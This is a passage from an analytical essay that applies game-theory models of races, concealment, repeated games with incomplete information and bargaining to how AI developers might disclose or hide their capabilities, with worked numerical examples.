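Findings also differ on how a distant laggard behaves. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard leaves a risky technology alone until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of that model, a larger gap lowered the risk when enmity was low but raised it when enmity was high. A very hostile rival may take more risks if it learns it is far behind, so a leader should consider how much its rival would mind losing before it publishes a large lead.

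Other work drops the assumption that the set of competitors is fixed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) add market structure and find that, above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect the result to be worse than nothing.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Each side in the 2016 and 2023 models chooses its safety level once, but real developers can watch each other and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that advance at the same steady speed until they stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as the more advanced firm keeps advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

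If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither goes past the point where the extra profit from continuing while its rival stands still no longer justifies the risk. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

Now suppose that news of one firm's stopping takes time to reach its rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, where the firms have already passed the ceiling, take the unit of time to be a year. The firms discount the future at 10% a year, and a continued race ends in disaster after one year on average. Measured in years of current profit, each firm's payoff is 10 if both stop at once, 1.18 if both race on, and 0.74 if it stops and its rival never notices. Stopping first is worthwhile if the rival takes less than 15 years on average to find out. This limit is long because a firm gives up little by leaving such a deadly race. If the news takes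 longer, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, although there may still be equilibria in which the firms stop.

Faster news prevents endless racing in this example, but each firm would still rather stop second. Both therefore keep racing for a while and push the technology past the ceiling. Shortening the delay in news reduces this overshoot roughly in proportion.

Here, developers learn late that a rival has stopped, which is as hard to prove as the absence of a stronger model. It is most valuable for the leader to prove that it has stopped, because only the leader's technology determines the risk. A laggard's proof helps indirectly, by affecting the leader's decision to continue. The further behind the laggard was when it stopped, the less reason the leader has to continue (or at least no more), so even a distant laggard may get the leader to stop sooner by proving that it has stopped.

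### When faster news backfires

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. The firms could still agree to stop on the same day, but each is tempted to keep going briefly to see whether the other has really stopped. When news arrives quickly, a firm loses little by waiting in this way, but if both firms wait, neither stops.

In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational. When news takes more than about 2.3 years on average, stopping together is an equilibrium, because waiting for confirmation is too dangerous. When news takes between about 7 months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it takes less than 7 months, stopping first becomes worth the risk, and restraint is possible again. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore be worse than none if it shortens the delay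 to the middle range.

This danger arises only for a narrow range of beliefs. Once each firm thinks its rival is more than about 12% likely to be rational, better monitoring no longer creates an interval in which every equilibrium ends in disaster. Developers who trust each other more than that have little reason to fear transparency on this account, at least with these numbers.

### When models stay internal for months

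In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, while a racing firm advances at speed 1. There is no risk as long as the best technology stays within what safety research can handle. Two equally advanced firms can therefore *pace*, meaning both develop at speed g and stay exactly at the safe limit.

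In one version of the model, a firm's new capability stays internal for a period L before it is deployed. Until then it earns nothing, endangers nobody and is invisible to the rival. A firm that secretly starts racing can therefore race for all of L before its rival sees anything. By the time the rival responds, the firm has a lead of L × (1 − g), which it keeps while both race. If g is one half and L is six months, the lead equals three months of racing.

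Whether this temptation destroys restraint depends on how dangerous the race is. Suppose a year of racing multiplies a firm's profits by about 1.5 and cuts its rival's by 30%, g is one half, and the firms discount the future at 10% a year. The risk is constant whenever technology is beyond the safe limit. Fudenberg and Koh's formula then gives these results.

| Yearly risk beyond the safe limit | Longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing |
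|---|---|
| 2% | None |
| 3% | 4.5 months |
| 4% | 13 months |
| 10% | 5.3 years |
| 20% or more | Any |

At 2%, racing simply pays both firms better than pacing does, and no amount of openness helps. At 20%, the danger alone is enough to restrain them. In between, a short lag makes a promise to pace believable and a long one doesn't. With a yearly risk of 3%, the ten months for which OpenAI kept o1 secret would be far too long, and the two and a half months of foresight that Buck now attributes to insiders would be short enough. (These figures for the economy and the risk are invented, so the comparison shows only that differences of a few months can matter.)

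Openness about internal models makes restraint possible, but both firms may still race, because racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, however short. The analysis also rests on the optimistic assumption that internal models are harmless until release.

For two developers that are roughly level, this is a strong argument for revealing internal progress early. Each gains by committing to do so, because its openness makes it safe for the other to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using outside evaluators who work within the company, such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. A firm has to make this commitment before it starts racing in secret, because after that it no longer wants its progress revealed.

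In the version of the model without a lag, a distant laggard races until it has caught up, and the leader may slow down to let it. The leader is more willing to do this if the laggard is catching up quickly. A laggard that wants the leader to wait should therefore make its progress visible rather than hide it, as it would if it hoped to overtake by surprise.

### Hiding a breakthrough so that the rival wastes its time

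A developer may also hide something that is useful only for building the final product, such as a faster training method. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms racing to finish a product, where the first to finish takes the whole prize. Each firm can build the product with the existing method or look for a faster one first.

Suppose the stages of development take random times that average 12 months for finishing with the existing method, 8 months for finding a new one, and one more month for finishing with the new one. Both firms start by searching, since 9 months is less than 12. One of them finds the new method. If the other knows this, it should stop searching and try to finish first with the old method, which gives it one chance in 13 of winning. If it doesn't know, it keeps searching and has only one chance in 18. Secrecy helps the discoverer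 because its rival keeps searching for a method the discoverer already has.

The discoverer could instead patent the method and license it to its rival. Both would then finish sooner on average, and the licence fee would compensate the discoverer for the extra competition. But the fee depends on how well the rival would do without a licence, and the patent improves the rival's prospects by revealing that it should change course.

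Kim and Poggi find that firms conceal everything only if the prize is large compared with the cost of the race and a firm that made a discovery independently has a good chance of keeping the right to use it after a rival patents it. When that protection is weak, a firm discloses and licenses its discovery because the rival may otherwise patent the method and shut it out. In a middle range, firms disclose some of the time.

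AI developers seem closer to the conditions for concealment. The prize is enormous, and a company that quietly uses a training trick probably doesn't worry much that a competitor's patent will stop it. The company has good reason to keep quiet if a close rival would change its plans on hearing of the discovery, but gains nothing from secrecy if the rival would do the same thing anyway. Kim and Poggi count the slower progress caused by secrecy as a loss to society, but their model doesn't include disasters. Some of that delay might be welcome if the product were dangerous.

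### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A leader can also offer its knowledge in exchange for concessions. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, studies a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a similar bargain, in which most states are open about their nuclear capabilities and get help with peaceful technology.

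Knowledge shared by the leader stays with the laggard and preserves its ability to resume the race if the leader breaks its word. The pact can therefore be self-enforcing, and neither side needs perfect monitoring. If the leader offered money instead, the laggard might not believe that the payments would continue.

Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A close second presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up, and a distant laggard poses too little threat for the leader to keep sharing knowledge in exchange for restraint. A leader that wants a pact has to reveal enough to show that its knowledge is worth having, but should choose discoveries that don't help with the technology it wants the laggard not to pursue. A distant laggard has a reason to exaggerate its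 capability, because the leader will share knowledge only if it believes the laggard could otherwise become a serious competitor.

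## How much to reveal when the same game is repeated

When a developer acts on private information, its actions reveal some of that information, and over a long series of talks its counterpart can combine these clues. A leader that repeatedly trades knowledge for a laggard's restraint reveals a little in each round about how much it has left to trade. A developer also gives clues when it fights hard over one clause of an agreement and gives way on the next.

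*Non-Zero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Hart, 1982) illustrates the dilemma with a trader who learns that a small company has just developed a very profitable product. If he buys a great many shares, everyone notices and the price shoots up before he can profit. If he buys only a few, he earns almost nothing from what he knows. He should buy some amount in between. The other traders have a problem too, because somebody may be buying heavily only to make them believe in a product that doesn't exist.

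### A question from disarmament

The theory of these situations began as advice on arms control. Between 1965 and 1968, Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns worked on gradual disarmament under contract to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Neither country could tell what a given agreement would be worth to it, because it didn't know the other's arsenal or weapons technology. The reports were hard to get until MIT Press published them in Aumann's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information, vol 1* (1995). Sorin, in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, a review of that book, recalls finding them cited in 1978 and getting copies only because he happened to meet a colleague who had them.

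The 1966 report, reprinted as Aumann (2025), *Game Theoretic Aspects of Gradual Disarmament*, already has a section on each of the three possible answers to the trader's question. Judging by their headings, the sections cover the cases where a player cannot benefit from his information in the long run, where he should disclose it, and where he should partially disclose it.

In the basic model, one of two versions of a game is chosen at random, and only the informed side learns which. The two sides then play that version repeatedly. In each round they move at the same time and then see each other's moves, but the counterpart doesn't see its own score, which would reveal the version. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains the other loses. Both sides care only about their average score over a very long run.

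Suppose the informed developer has a secret lead in either coding or robotics, and let p be the probability the counterpart assigns to coding. Let u(p) be the average payoff per round that the developer can guarantee itself if it ignores its knowledge of which lead it has. The payoffs in the next three games come from Renault's encyclopedia article *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, which shares the book's title. The stories about coding and robotics are invented.

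### Revealing nothing, and revealing everything

In each round of the first game, the developer competes in one of two fields and the counterpart guards one. The developer scores 1 if it leads in the field where it competes and the counterpart is guarding the other, and 0 otherwise.

If p is 1/2 and there is only one round, the developer should compete where it leads. The counterpart guards the wrong field half the time, so the developer expects 1/2. But this choice reveals where it leads, so from the second round on the counterpart guards that field and the developer gets nothing. If the developer instead chooses its field by coin toss, it picks the right one half the time and finds it unguarded half of those times. It then expects only 1/4 a round, but it can expect this in every round, so by the third round its expected total is higher. The same reasoning gives u(p) = p(1 − p) for other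 beliefs, and the developer can't do better than that in the long run, so it should reveal nothing.

A developer has less reason to hide its lead as the last round approaches. In a game of two rounds, its best plan is to toss the coin in the first and use its lead in the second, for an average payoff of 3/8 per round. Renault shows that the informed side's average payoff can never rise as the number of rounds grows. Here it starts at 1/2 for a single round and falls towards 1/4. A developer that expects its next model to decide the race is in effect playing the last round, and no longer has a reason to hide its lead.

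In the second game, the developer has a weak field to avoid instead of a strong one to exploit. It loses 1 if it competes in its weak field while the counterpart is contesting that field, and gets 0 otherwise. Let p now be the probability that coding is the safe field. If the developer ignores its information, its expected payoff in each round is u(p) = −p(1 − p), which is −1/4 when p is 1/2. If it always stays in the safe field, it loses nothing. The counterpart soon works out which field is safe but can't use that knowledge. The developer should therefore use all its information, even though doing so reveals it.

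Aumann and Maschler proved a general rule that covers both games. The long-run value is the *concavification* of u, written cav u, the smallest function that is never below u and never bends upwards. On a graph, it looks like a string stretched tight over the curve of u.

The developer can reach any point on the string by sending a signal that leaves the counterpart with one of two beliefs, then ignoring whatever else it knows. Its payoff is the average of u at those two beliefs. It can't get above the string in the long run, because the counterpart's belief eventually settles, and from then on the developer must be playing almost as if it knew no more than the counterpart does.

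The curve p(1 − p) is concave, so its concave envelope (the lowest concave curve on or above it) is the curve itself, and the developer gains nothing by moving the counterpart's belief. The curve −p(1 − p) is convex, so its concave envelope is the horizontal line at zero between p = 0 and p = 1, the two points where the counterpart is certain.

### Revealing part of the truth

In the third game, the counterpart can guard coding, guard robotics, or guard neither and compete directly. The developer works in one of the two fields, but where it works matters only if the counterpart competes. The table gives the developer's score.

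| Counterpart's move | If the developer leads in coding | If the developer leads in robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Guards robotics | 4 | 0 |
| Guards coding | 0 | 4 |
| Competes head-on | 2 if it works in coding, −2 if in robotics | −2 if it works in coding, 2 if in robotics |

In matrix form, these are [4, 0, 2; 4, 0, −2] and [0, 4, −2; 0, 4, 2]. The rows are the developer's choices of field, and the columns are the counterpart's three moves.

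When p = 1/2, as before, a developer that always works in the field where it leads fully reveals which field that is, so the counterpart guards it and the developer gets 0. The developer can reveal nothing by ignoring what it knows, but then the counterpart competes head-on, the wins and losses cancel, and the developer still gets 0.

But suppose the counterpart is 75% sure of coding and sees the developer work in coding every round. It would then lose 0.75 × 4 = 3 a round by guarding robotics, 0.25 × 4 = 1 by guarding coding, and 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1 by competing, so it can't get its loss below 1. The same is true, with the fields exchanged, if it is 75% sure of robotics. The graph of u therefore has two peaks of height 1, at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4, with a dip to 0 between them. The string runs straight from peak to peak, so its height at 1/2 is 1.

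To get there, the developer draws lots once, before the first round. If it leads in coding, it chooses coding with probability 3/4 and robotics with probability 1/4. If it leads in robotics, the odds are the other way round. It then works in the chosen field in every round, whatever happens. A counterpart that sees it working in coding applies Bayes' rule:

P(leads in coding | works in coding) = (1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 3/4

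A developer can build such a signal for any target beliefs whose average, weighted by how often each will occur, equals the counterpart's initial belief. If p is 0.4, the counterpart's belief must move to 3/4 three times in ten and to 1/4 the other seven, since 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.4. The developer achieves this by choosing coding 56.25% of the time if it leads in coding and 12.5% of the time if it doesn't. This raises the developer's value from 0.4 to 1. The developer should reveal nothing if p is already below 1/4 or above 3/4, because the curve and the string coincide there.

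The developer might be tempted to cheat by always working where it leads while the counterpart thinks that it is drawing lots. The counterpart can protect itself. Against a developer that works in coding every round, it can guard coding half the time and compete the other half. A developer that leads in coding then averages 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, and one that leads in robotics averages 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. Neither gains by changing the odds of its lottery. In the general version of this defence, which uses a theorem of David Blackwell's, the counterpart keeps a running score for each version of the game and pushes back whichever score has risen too high. It doesn't need to know anything about the developer's lottery. (Experimenters have since had people play games like these, to see whether they hide and reveal as the theory recommends.)

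### How far beliefs can move

A counterpart that reasons correctly can't expect its own belief to drift in one direction. If it did, it could move its belief there straight away. So the average of its possible beliefs tomorrow equals its belief today, and this limits how much its belief can move over the whole game. The expected squares of the changes add up to the expected square of the final belief minus the square of the first one. Since no probability is larger than 1, that total is at most

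p − p² = p(1 − p)

or 0.25 if the counterpart starts at 1/2. Full revelation uses up the 0.25 at once, because the belief jumps by 0.5 and 0.5² is 0.25. The lottery in the third game uses 0.25² = 0.0625, a quarter of the budget. A belief that starts at 1/2 can't move by as much as 0.25 in more than four rounds on average, however long the talks go on.

The budget also limits how much the developer can profit. It uses its information only to the extent that its moves depend on the truth, and moves that depend on the truth shift the counterpart's belief to the same extent. Renault's version of the proof shows that over n rounds the developer's average per round exceeds cav u by at most

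2M × √(p(1 − p)) / √n

where M is the largest payoff in the game, gains and losses alike. In the third game M is 4, so with p at 1/2 the limit is 4/√n. That is 0.4 a round over 100 rounds and 0.2 over 400.

This bound is loose for talks of realistic length. Two developers that meet every three months for four years play 16 rounds, and the bound then allows an extra gain of 1 a round, which equals the whole long-run value of the third game. The theorem describes the long-run result for patient developers, and a few years of talks may be too short to reach it.

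In some games the informed side's gain per round shrinks no faster than 1/√n, so the square root has the right order. Renault gives an example, worked out by Mertens and Zamir, with a long-run value of zero. Starting from p = 1/2, the informed side can earn about 0.4/√n a round, which totals about 4 points over 100 rounds and 8 over 400. A single revelation could not keep producing more as the game gets longer, so the informed side has to reveal its secret in small amounts over many rounds.

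The timing of disclosure depends on what the counterpart can do with each piece of information and how long the developer keeps profiting before the counterpart acts on it. The budget doesn't determine the timing. The developer in the third game sends its whole signal at the start, the one in the two-round version of the first game waits until the end, and in Mertens and Zamir's game the information comes out gradually.

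### Agreements that both sides want

Developers discussing a cap are in a non-zero-sum game, since both may lose from a race that a cap would have prevented. The last of the 1968 reports is about such games. One of its conclusions, as Sorin notes, is that two sides can fail to cooperate even when cooperation is feasible and better for both, because one side lacks information and has no reason to trust the other.

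Cooperation, when possible, can take the form of a *joint plan*. The informed side announces something about its type, possibly after drawing lots, and the announcement sets a schedule of moves for both sides. If either side departs from the schedule, the other punishes it from then on.

The cap example shows how this can help. Its payoffs are now per period, and either side can force a race in any period. As before, a loose cap gives the developer 60 and the counterpart 40, and a tight cap gives the developer 40 and the counterpart 60. A race is worth 55 to a strong type and 30 to a weak one, and the developer is strong with probability 25%. The following plan then works.

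| Announcement | Schedule | Worth to a strong type | Worth to a weak type | Worth to the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Strong" | Loose cap in two periods out of five, race in the other three | 57 | 42 | 30.4 |
| "Weak" | Tight cap in nine periods out of ten, loose cap in the tenth | 42 | 42 | 58 |

A strong type tells the truth because doing so gives it a payoff of 57 rather than 42. A weak type gains nothing by lying. The announcement is cheap talk, but the schedule makes it believable because racing instead of taking the loose cap lowers a strong type's payoff by only 5 a period, compared with 30 for a weak type. Once the counterpart knows the type, it also does better by keeping to the plan than by racing permanently (30.4 against 24, or 58 against 56).

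Both types and the counterpart do better than in the single-round equilibrium. The strong type gets 57 instead of 56.7, the weak type 42 instead of 40, and the counterpart 51.1 on average instead of 50. The two sides race in 15% of periods, compared with a third of single-round talks.

In theory, the plan also deters a counterpart that has learned the developer is weak from asking for a tighter cap next time. If the counterpart does ask, the developer races forever, and the counterpart gets 56 instead of 58. But carrying out this threat would reduce a weak developer's own payoff from 42 to 30, so the counterpart may well doubt the threat. Hart's theory of such plans doesn't require that a party would want to carry out its threats.

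### Conversations with many steps

Hart's main result, published in its final form in 1985, describes every equilibrium of these games when there are two infinitely patient players, one of whom knows more. Each equilibrium is equivalent to a series of communications followed by a fixed schedule, during which the informed side reveals nothing more. Punishments keep both sides to the schedule. The only communications are signals from the informed side and *jointly controlled lotteries*.

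A jointly controlled lottery lets two parties toss a fair coin without trusting each other. Suppose two developers would accept either of two agreements, but each prefers a different one. Each secretly picks heads or tails, and they show their choices at the same moment. If the choices match, they sign the first agreement, and if not, the second. If a developer picks at random, the chance of a match is one half whatever the other picks, so the other can't tilt the result.

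A signal changes the counterpart's belief. The informed side must expect the same payoff from every signal it might send, or it would send only the best one. A lottery changes both sides' expected payoffs but not the counterpart's belief, because its result doesn't depend on the secret.

Some agreements need both, in alternation, with no fixed limit on the number of steps. Renault reproduces a geometric example by Aumann and Hart, which is easier to follow as a conversation. In each pair below, the first number is the probability the counterpart assigns to the developer being strong, and the second is the developer's expected payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two sides can settle only at four points: (1/3, 0), (0, 2/3), (2/3, 1) and (1, 1/3). They start at (1/3, 1/3).

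1. A lottery either settles the matter at (1/3, 0) or takes them to (1/3, 2/3).
2. From there, a signal either settles it at (0, 2/3) or takes them to (2/3, 2/3).
3. Another lottery settles it at (2/3, 1) or takes them to (2/3, 1/3).
4. Another signal settles it at (1, 1/3) or takes them back to where they began.

Each step has an even chance of ending the conversation, so a conversation takes two steps on average, but no fixed number of steps is certain to be enough. If the two sides agreed beforehand to stop after ten, they would sometimes reach a point where neither could accept a final schedule. The earlier steps would also fail, because they rely on the later ones.

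The same thing can happen when the parties only talk and then act once. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) shows that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, even when one side is strictly better informed than the other. Whether the informed side should say more can depend on the outcome of a lottery that the two sides conduct through their messages. The less informed side has to speak too, so that neither side controls the outcome alone.

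Forges extends the analysis to hard information. In the leading example, an expert who can prove what he knows does better, whatever his type, by waiting until well into the conversation to prove it. Unraveling starts with the developer that has the best evidence, but when a conversation has several stages, even that developer may prefer to talk before offering proof.

### Patient developers and a limited number of revelations

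Hart's players care only about their average payoff over infinitely many rounds, so the first thousand rounds don't matter to them, whereas real developers care about this year. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* (Pęski, 2008) gives both sides the same discount factor, a little below 1, and requires that each side would carry out any threat it makes. The informed side has one of two types, and the counterpart's payoff depends on what the informed side does but not on its type.

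Pęski proves that, if the players are patient enough, equilibria with a limited number of revelations can come arbitrarily close to the payoffs of any equilibrium. The proof requires a technical condition that leaves enough room for rewards and punishments. The limit applies only to the number of rounds that contain a revelation, so the developer may make its last revelation very late and may never reveal everything.

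Earlier work by Shalev and Koren showed that when players are infinitely patient and the other assumptions are the same, the informed side can get any equilibrium payoff by revealing its type completely at the start. Pęski finds that discounting usually makes more outcomes possible, even when players are almost infinitely patient.

A counterpart that discounts future rounds can accept a bad round as a gamble. For example, suppose the counterpart's outside option is worth 50 a round and its discount factor is 0.9. It accepts a deal worth 40 now because there is a 75% chance that the developer will turn out to be weak, which would give the counterpart 60 a round from the next round on. If the developer turns out to be strong, the counterpart will get 50 a round instead. The expected average per round is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 57.5 = 55.75, which is more than the 50 it would get by refusing. But if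 the developer proves to be strong, the counterpart averages only 49 and would have done better to refuse. An infinitely patient counterpart never faces such a loss, because one bad round doesn't affect its long-run average.

This is closer to a real negotiation, in which a party often gives something away early in the hope of learning something in return. Two of Pęski's assumptions fit AI talks less well. A developer's payoff from a race depends heavily on whether its rival is strong, as in the cap example, and the two sides are unlikely to be equally patient, since one may expect to win soon.

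### When the secret changes

In all these models, the secret is set at random once and never changes, while a real developer's capability and compute keep growing. If both developers double their chips every six months, the same one stays ahead, so a model with a fixed secret may describe who is ahead fairly well, though it describes the number of chips each one has badly.

Renault discusses an extension in which the truth itself moves. Take the first game again, and let the lead stay in the same field from one round to the next with probability α and otherwise switch to the other. The long-run value is 1/4 if the lead never moves. For α between 1/2 and 2/3 it is

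α / (4α − 1)

which gives 0.50 at one end of that range and 0.40 at the other. When α is 1/2, last round's clue is worthless to the counterpart, and the developer can use its lead openly every time. When α is 2/3, open use would earn 1/3 a round and complete secrecy 1/4, so the developer does best by giving away part of the truth again and again.

With talks every three months and a lead that lasts two and a half years on average, α would be 0.9. Open use then earns only 0.1, while secrecy still earns 0.25. Renault lists the exact value at 0.9 as an open question, so the theory is incomplete for a case that may be realistic. Still, hiding an advantage seems clearly better than using it when change is slow, and worse when change is fast.

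A changing secret also refills the budget for changes of belief. If the developer reveals everything at α = 0.9, the counterpart begins the next round only 90% sure, which makes room for further changes worth 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Revelations can then go on for as long as the talks do, at a rate that depends on how quickly the old ones go out of date. (Changing information has further effects when the two sides are bargaining over a single deal.)

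Growth causes more trouble for the joint plan, which had a strong developer race in three periods out of five and then return to the cap as if nothing had changed. A year of racing would leave both developers with stronger models, and perhaps put one so far ahead that it no longer wanted the cap. Something less drastic would have to replace the racing periods, such as a burdensome inspection that a strong developer minds less than a weak one does.

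### Hidden moves, and secrets on both sides

The basic model assumes that the counterpart sees every move, but much of what an AI developer does happens inside its own data centres, where it can use its information without revealing it. In the first game, if the counterpart never saw which field the developer competed in, the developer could compete where it leads in every round and get 1/2 each time, twice what it gets when the counterpart is watching. Aumann and Maschler extended their theorem to cover this case. The value is still a concavification, but u is now the best the developer can do without letting the counterpart *see* any difference, which may be much more than it could get by ignoring what it knows. When the counterpart sees the moves only imperfectly, the extra gain can also fade more slowly, roughly with the cube root of the number of rounds instead of the square root.

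Finally, each side usually has secrets, as the two countries in the disarmament problem did. An infinitely repeated zero-sum game may then have no value. In an example by Mertens and Zamir, one player can guarantee itself no more than −1/4, while the other can't be sure of holding it below 0. Whichever player can respond to the other's way of revealing information gains the difference. Sorin describes how that player reveals nothing until it has learned almost everything it can from its opponent's play, and only then begins to use what it knows. If two AI developers both try this, each will spend the early rounds waiting for the other to reveal something.

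## Why disclosure in bargaining comes slowly or late

In the zero-sum repeated game, developers lose nothing by waiting for each other to reveal something, because only the long-run average payoff counts. When they bargain over a deal that would help both, they go without its benefits for as long as they wait. Both therefore have a reason to settle quickly. A well-known result in economics predicts that they will, but talks drag on when one of its assumptions fails.

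### Why rapid offers should settle the matter

Suppose the counterpart will sign a cap if the developer gives up something in return, such as some of its chips. The counterpart loses nothing by signing. The cap is worth 3 to a weak developer, which needs it badly, and 1 to a strong one, and the counterpart thinks the developer is equally likely to be either. In each round, the counterpart names the concession it wants, and the developer accepts or refuses. Each round of delay halves the value of a deal to both sides. The numbers come from *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture* (Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson, 1985), which uses the same mathematics for a monopolist selling to customers.

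If the counterpart could insist on 3 forever, it would get 3 from the weak type and nothing from the strong one, or 1.5 on average. But it can't keep insisting on 3, because once weak types have accepted, a refusal means the developer is strong, and a concession of 1 is better than none. The weak type foresees that by waiting a round it would give up only 1 and keep 2, which is worth 1 today, so it won't give up more than 2 now. The counterpart therefore asks for 2, which the weak type accepts, and if refused asks for 1 in the next round. Its expected gain is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.25.

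Economists call this *screening*. Each offer sorts the types, and a strong developer shows its strength by refusing.

As the rounds get shorter, the discount factor δ from one to the next approaches 1. The weak type will give up at most 3 − 2δ in the first round, which is 2 when δ is 0.5, 1.2 when it is 0.9, and 1.02 when it is 0.99. The counterpart can't make up for this by lowering its demands in many small steps. By a formula in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000), these talks end by the second round however short the rounds are. Even a counterpart that starts 90% sure the developer is weak needs at most six rounds. If it makes an offer every day, the talks end within a week, and the weak type gives up hardly more than the strong one.

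This is the *Coase conjecture*, after the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling durable goods loses its power over prices if it can change them often. Gul and colleagues proved it for cases where both sides know that some deal would benefit them. If they aren't sure of that, the proof also requires that the developer's response to the current offer does not depend on earlier offers.

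Ausubel and colleagues conclude that long delays in this setting can come only from limits on how often the parties can make offers, or from large differences in their impatience, which makes real delays harder to explain. Developers that exchange proposals only at quarterly meetings do face a limit on how often they can make offers, so their meeting schedule is one reason for slow disclosure.

Disclosure also depends on who makes the offers. If the informed developer makes all of them, it asks for the cap in return for nothing, and the counterpart agrees at once without learning anything about the developer. If the two sides take turns, a deal takes longer than when only the counterpart makes offers. Both types of informed developer then use their turns to make proposals they know the counterpart will reject, because a weak type would reveal its weakness by making a serious proposal.

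### When the secret matters to both sides

In the example, the counterpart gives up the same amount by signing, whatever the developer is hiding. But a rival's compute affects what both sides gain or lose, because a developer with more chips gives up more by halting its training runs, and everyone else benefits more from the halt.

Suppose the counterpart offers to pay the developer to halt frontier training for good. Halting costs a weak type 10 and a strong type 60. It is worth 30 to the counterpart if the developer is weak and 80 if it is strong, so either way there is a gain of 20 to share. The counterpart thinks the developer is strong with probability 25%. If it offers 60, both types accept, and the halt is worth

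0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 30 = 42.5

to it on average, so it loses 17.5. Offering 60 breaks even only when the counterpart is 60% sure that the developer is strong. (If the halt were worth 80 whatever the type, the counterpart could afford to pay 60 from the start, and rapid offers would again produce a quick agreement.)

To get from 25% to 60%, the counterpart needs most weak types to sign first, and it won't pay them more than the 30 that their halt is worth. A weak type that signs for 30 keeps 20, and one that holds out for 60 keeps 50. It signs for 30 only if the offer of 60 is so far off that 50 then is worth no more than 20 now. With a discount factor of 0.5 a year, which might suit a developer expecting a quick end to the race, the wait must be at least 16 months. With a factor of 0.9, it must be almost nine years. Making offers more often doesn't shorten the wait, because weak types sign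 for 30 only to avoid waiting.

The counterpart can stick to such a wait only while its belief is exactly 60%, because an offer of 60 then gains it nothing. Some weak types must therefore hold out along with the strong ones, as in the single-round cap example.

*Bargaining with Interdependent Values* (Deneckere and Liang, 2006) shows that in this kind of bargaining, when the hidden fact matters enough to both sides, agreements come in bursts separated by long delays. In the example, the developer probably signs in the first few days, and if it doesn't, nothing happens for more than a year. A counterpart that was 60% sure at the start that the developer was strong wouldn't need to wait. Evidence that only raised its belief from 25% to 60% could therefore save at least 16 months.

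Sometimes the two sides can't make a deal even when both would benefit. Ausubel and colleagues give a case in which the developer's cost of halting is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the halt is worth β times that cost to the counterpart. If the counterpart offers p, only developers with costs below p accept. Their average cost is p/2, so the halt is worth βp/2 on average. When β is below 2, this is less than p, so the counterpart would lose on average whatever it offered. With β at 1.5, the counterpart therefore makes no offer, although a deal would always benefit both sides, and a better-designed bargaining procedure wouldn't help.

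Vincent's *Bargaining With Common Values* also finds that long delays are typical when the two sides' valuations are correlated. In one example, the parties rationally break off talks even though both know they could gain from a deal.

### The ratchet effect

The bargaining described so far ends with a single deal. If the parties negotiate a new deal each round, a developer that accepts a low offer this time will get a low offer next time. This is called the *ratchet effect* because good performance raises the standard, which never comes down again. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) mentions garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive.

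Suppose the counterpart pays the developer to halt for one round at a time. Halting for a round costs a weak developer 1 and a strong one 3, the counterpart values each halted round at 4, and the discount factor is 0.9. Once the counterpart knows the developer's type, it pays exactly what halting costs that type. A weak developer therefore makes no profit if the counterpart knows it is weak, but makes 3 − 1 = 2 a round if the counterpart believes it is strong.

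If one round remains after today's, a weak type that refuses today's offer passes for strong and gains 2 tomorrow, which is worth 1.8 now. To get it to accept today and reveal that it is weak, an offer must cover that 1.8 plus its halting cost of 1, or 2.8 in total. The strong type refuses 2.8 because halting costs it 3, so an offer of 2.8 separates the two types.

With two rounds to come, a weak type gains 2 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 3.42 by passing for strong, and it needs an offer of 4.42 to reveal itself. But a strong type would accept 4.42 too, because it would gain 1.42 by halting today and then refuse the low offers that followed. No offer separates the two types, because any offer high enough to make the weak type reveal itself also attracts the strong one.

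The same calculation works for any number of rounds. Let D be the combined weight of all later rounds, where the present round has a weight of 1. The weak type needs 1 + 2D, and the strong type accepts anything above 3, so the counterpart can obtain full disclosure only if D is at most 1. This requires a discount factor of at most about 0.62 with two later rounds, and at most 0.5 with infinitely many. Developers that expect to negotiate for years will therefore find full disclosure much harder to arrange than those that expect to meet twice.

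Even when the counterpart can make an offer that would reveal the developer's type, it may prefer not to. Suppose it believes the developer is strong with probability 25%, and one round remains after this one. Offering 2.8 today would reveal the type and is worth 3.15 to the counterpart over the two rounds. Offering 1 today, and 1 again if the developer refuses, is worth 3.9, although it leaves some weak types undiscovered for a round. The weak type accepts the first offer five times in six, and a refusal raises the counterpart's belief that the developer is strong to two thirds. At that belief, offering 1 or 3 in the last round is equally good for the counterpart, so it can offer 1 again, and a weak developer gains nothing by bluffing.

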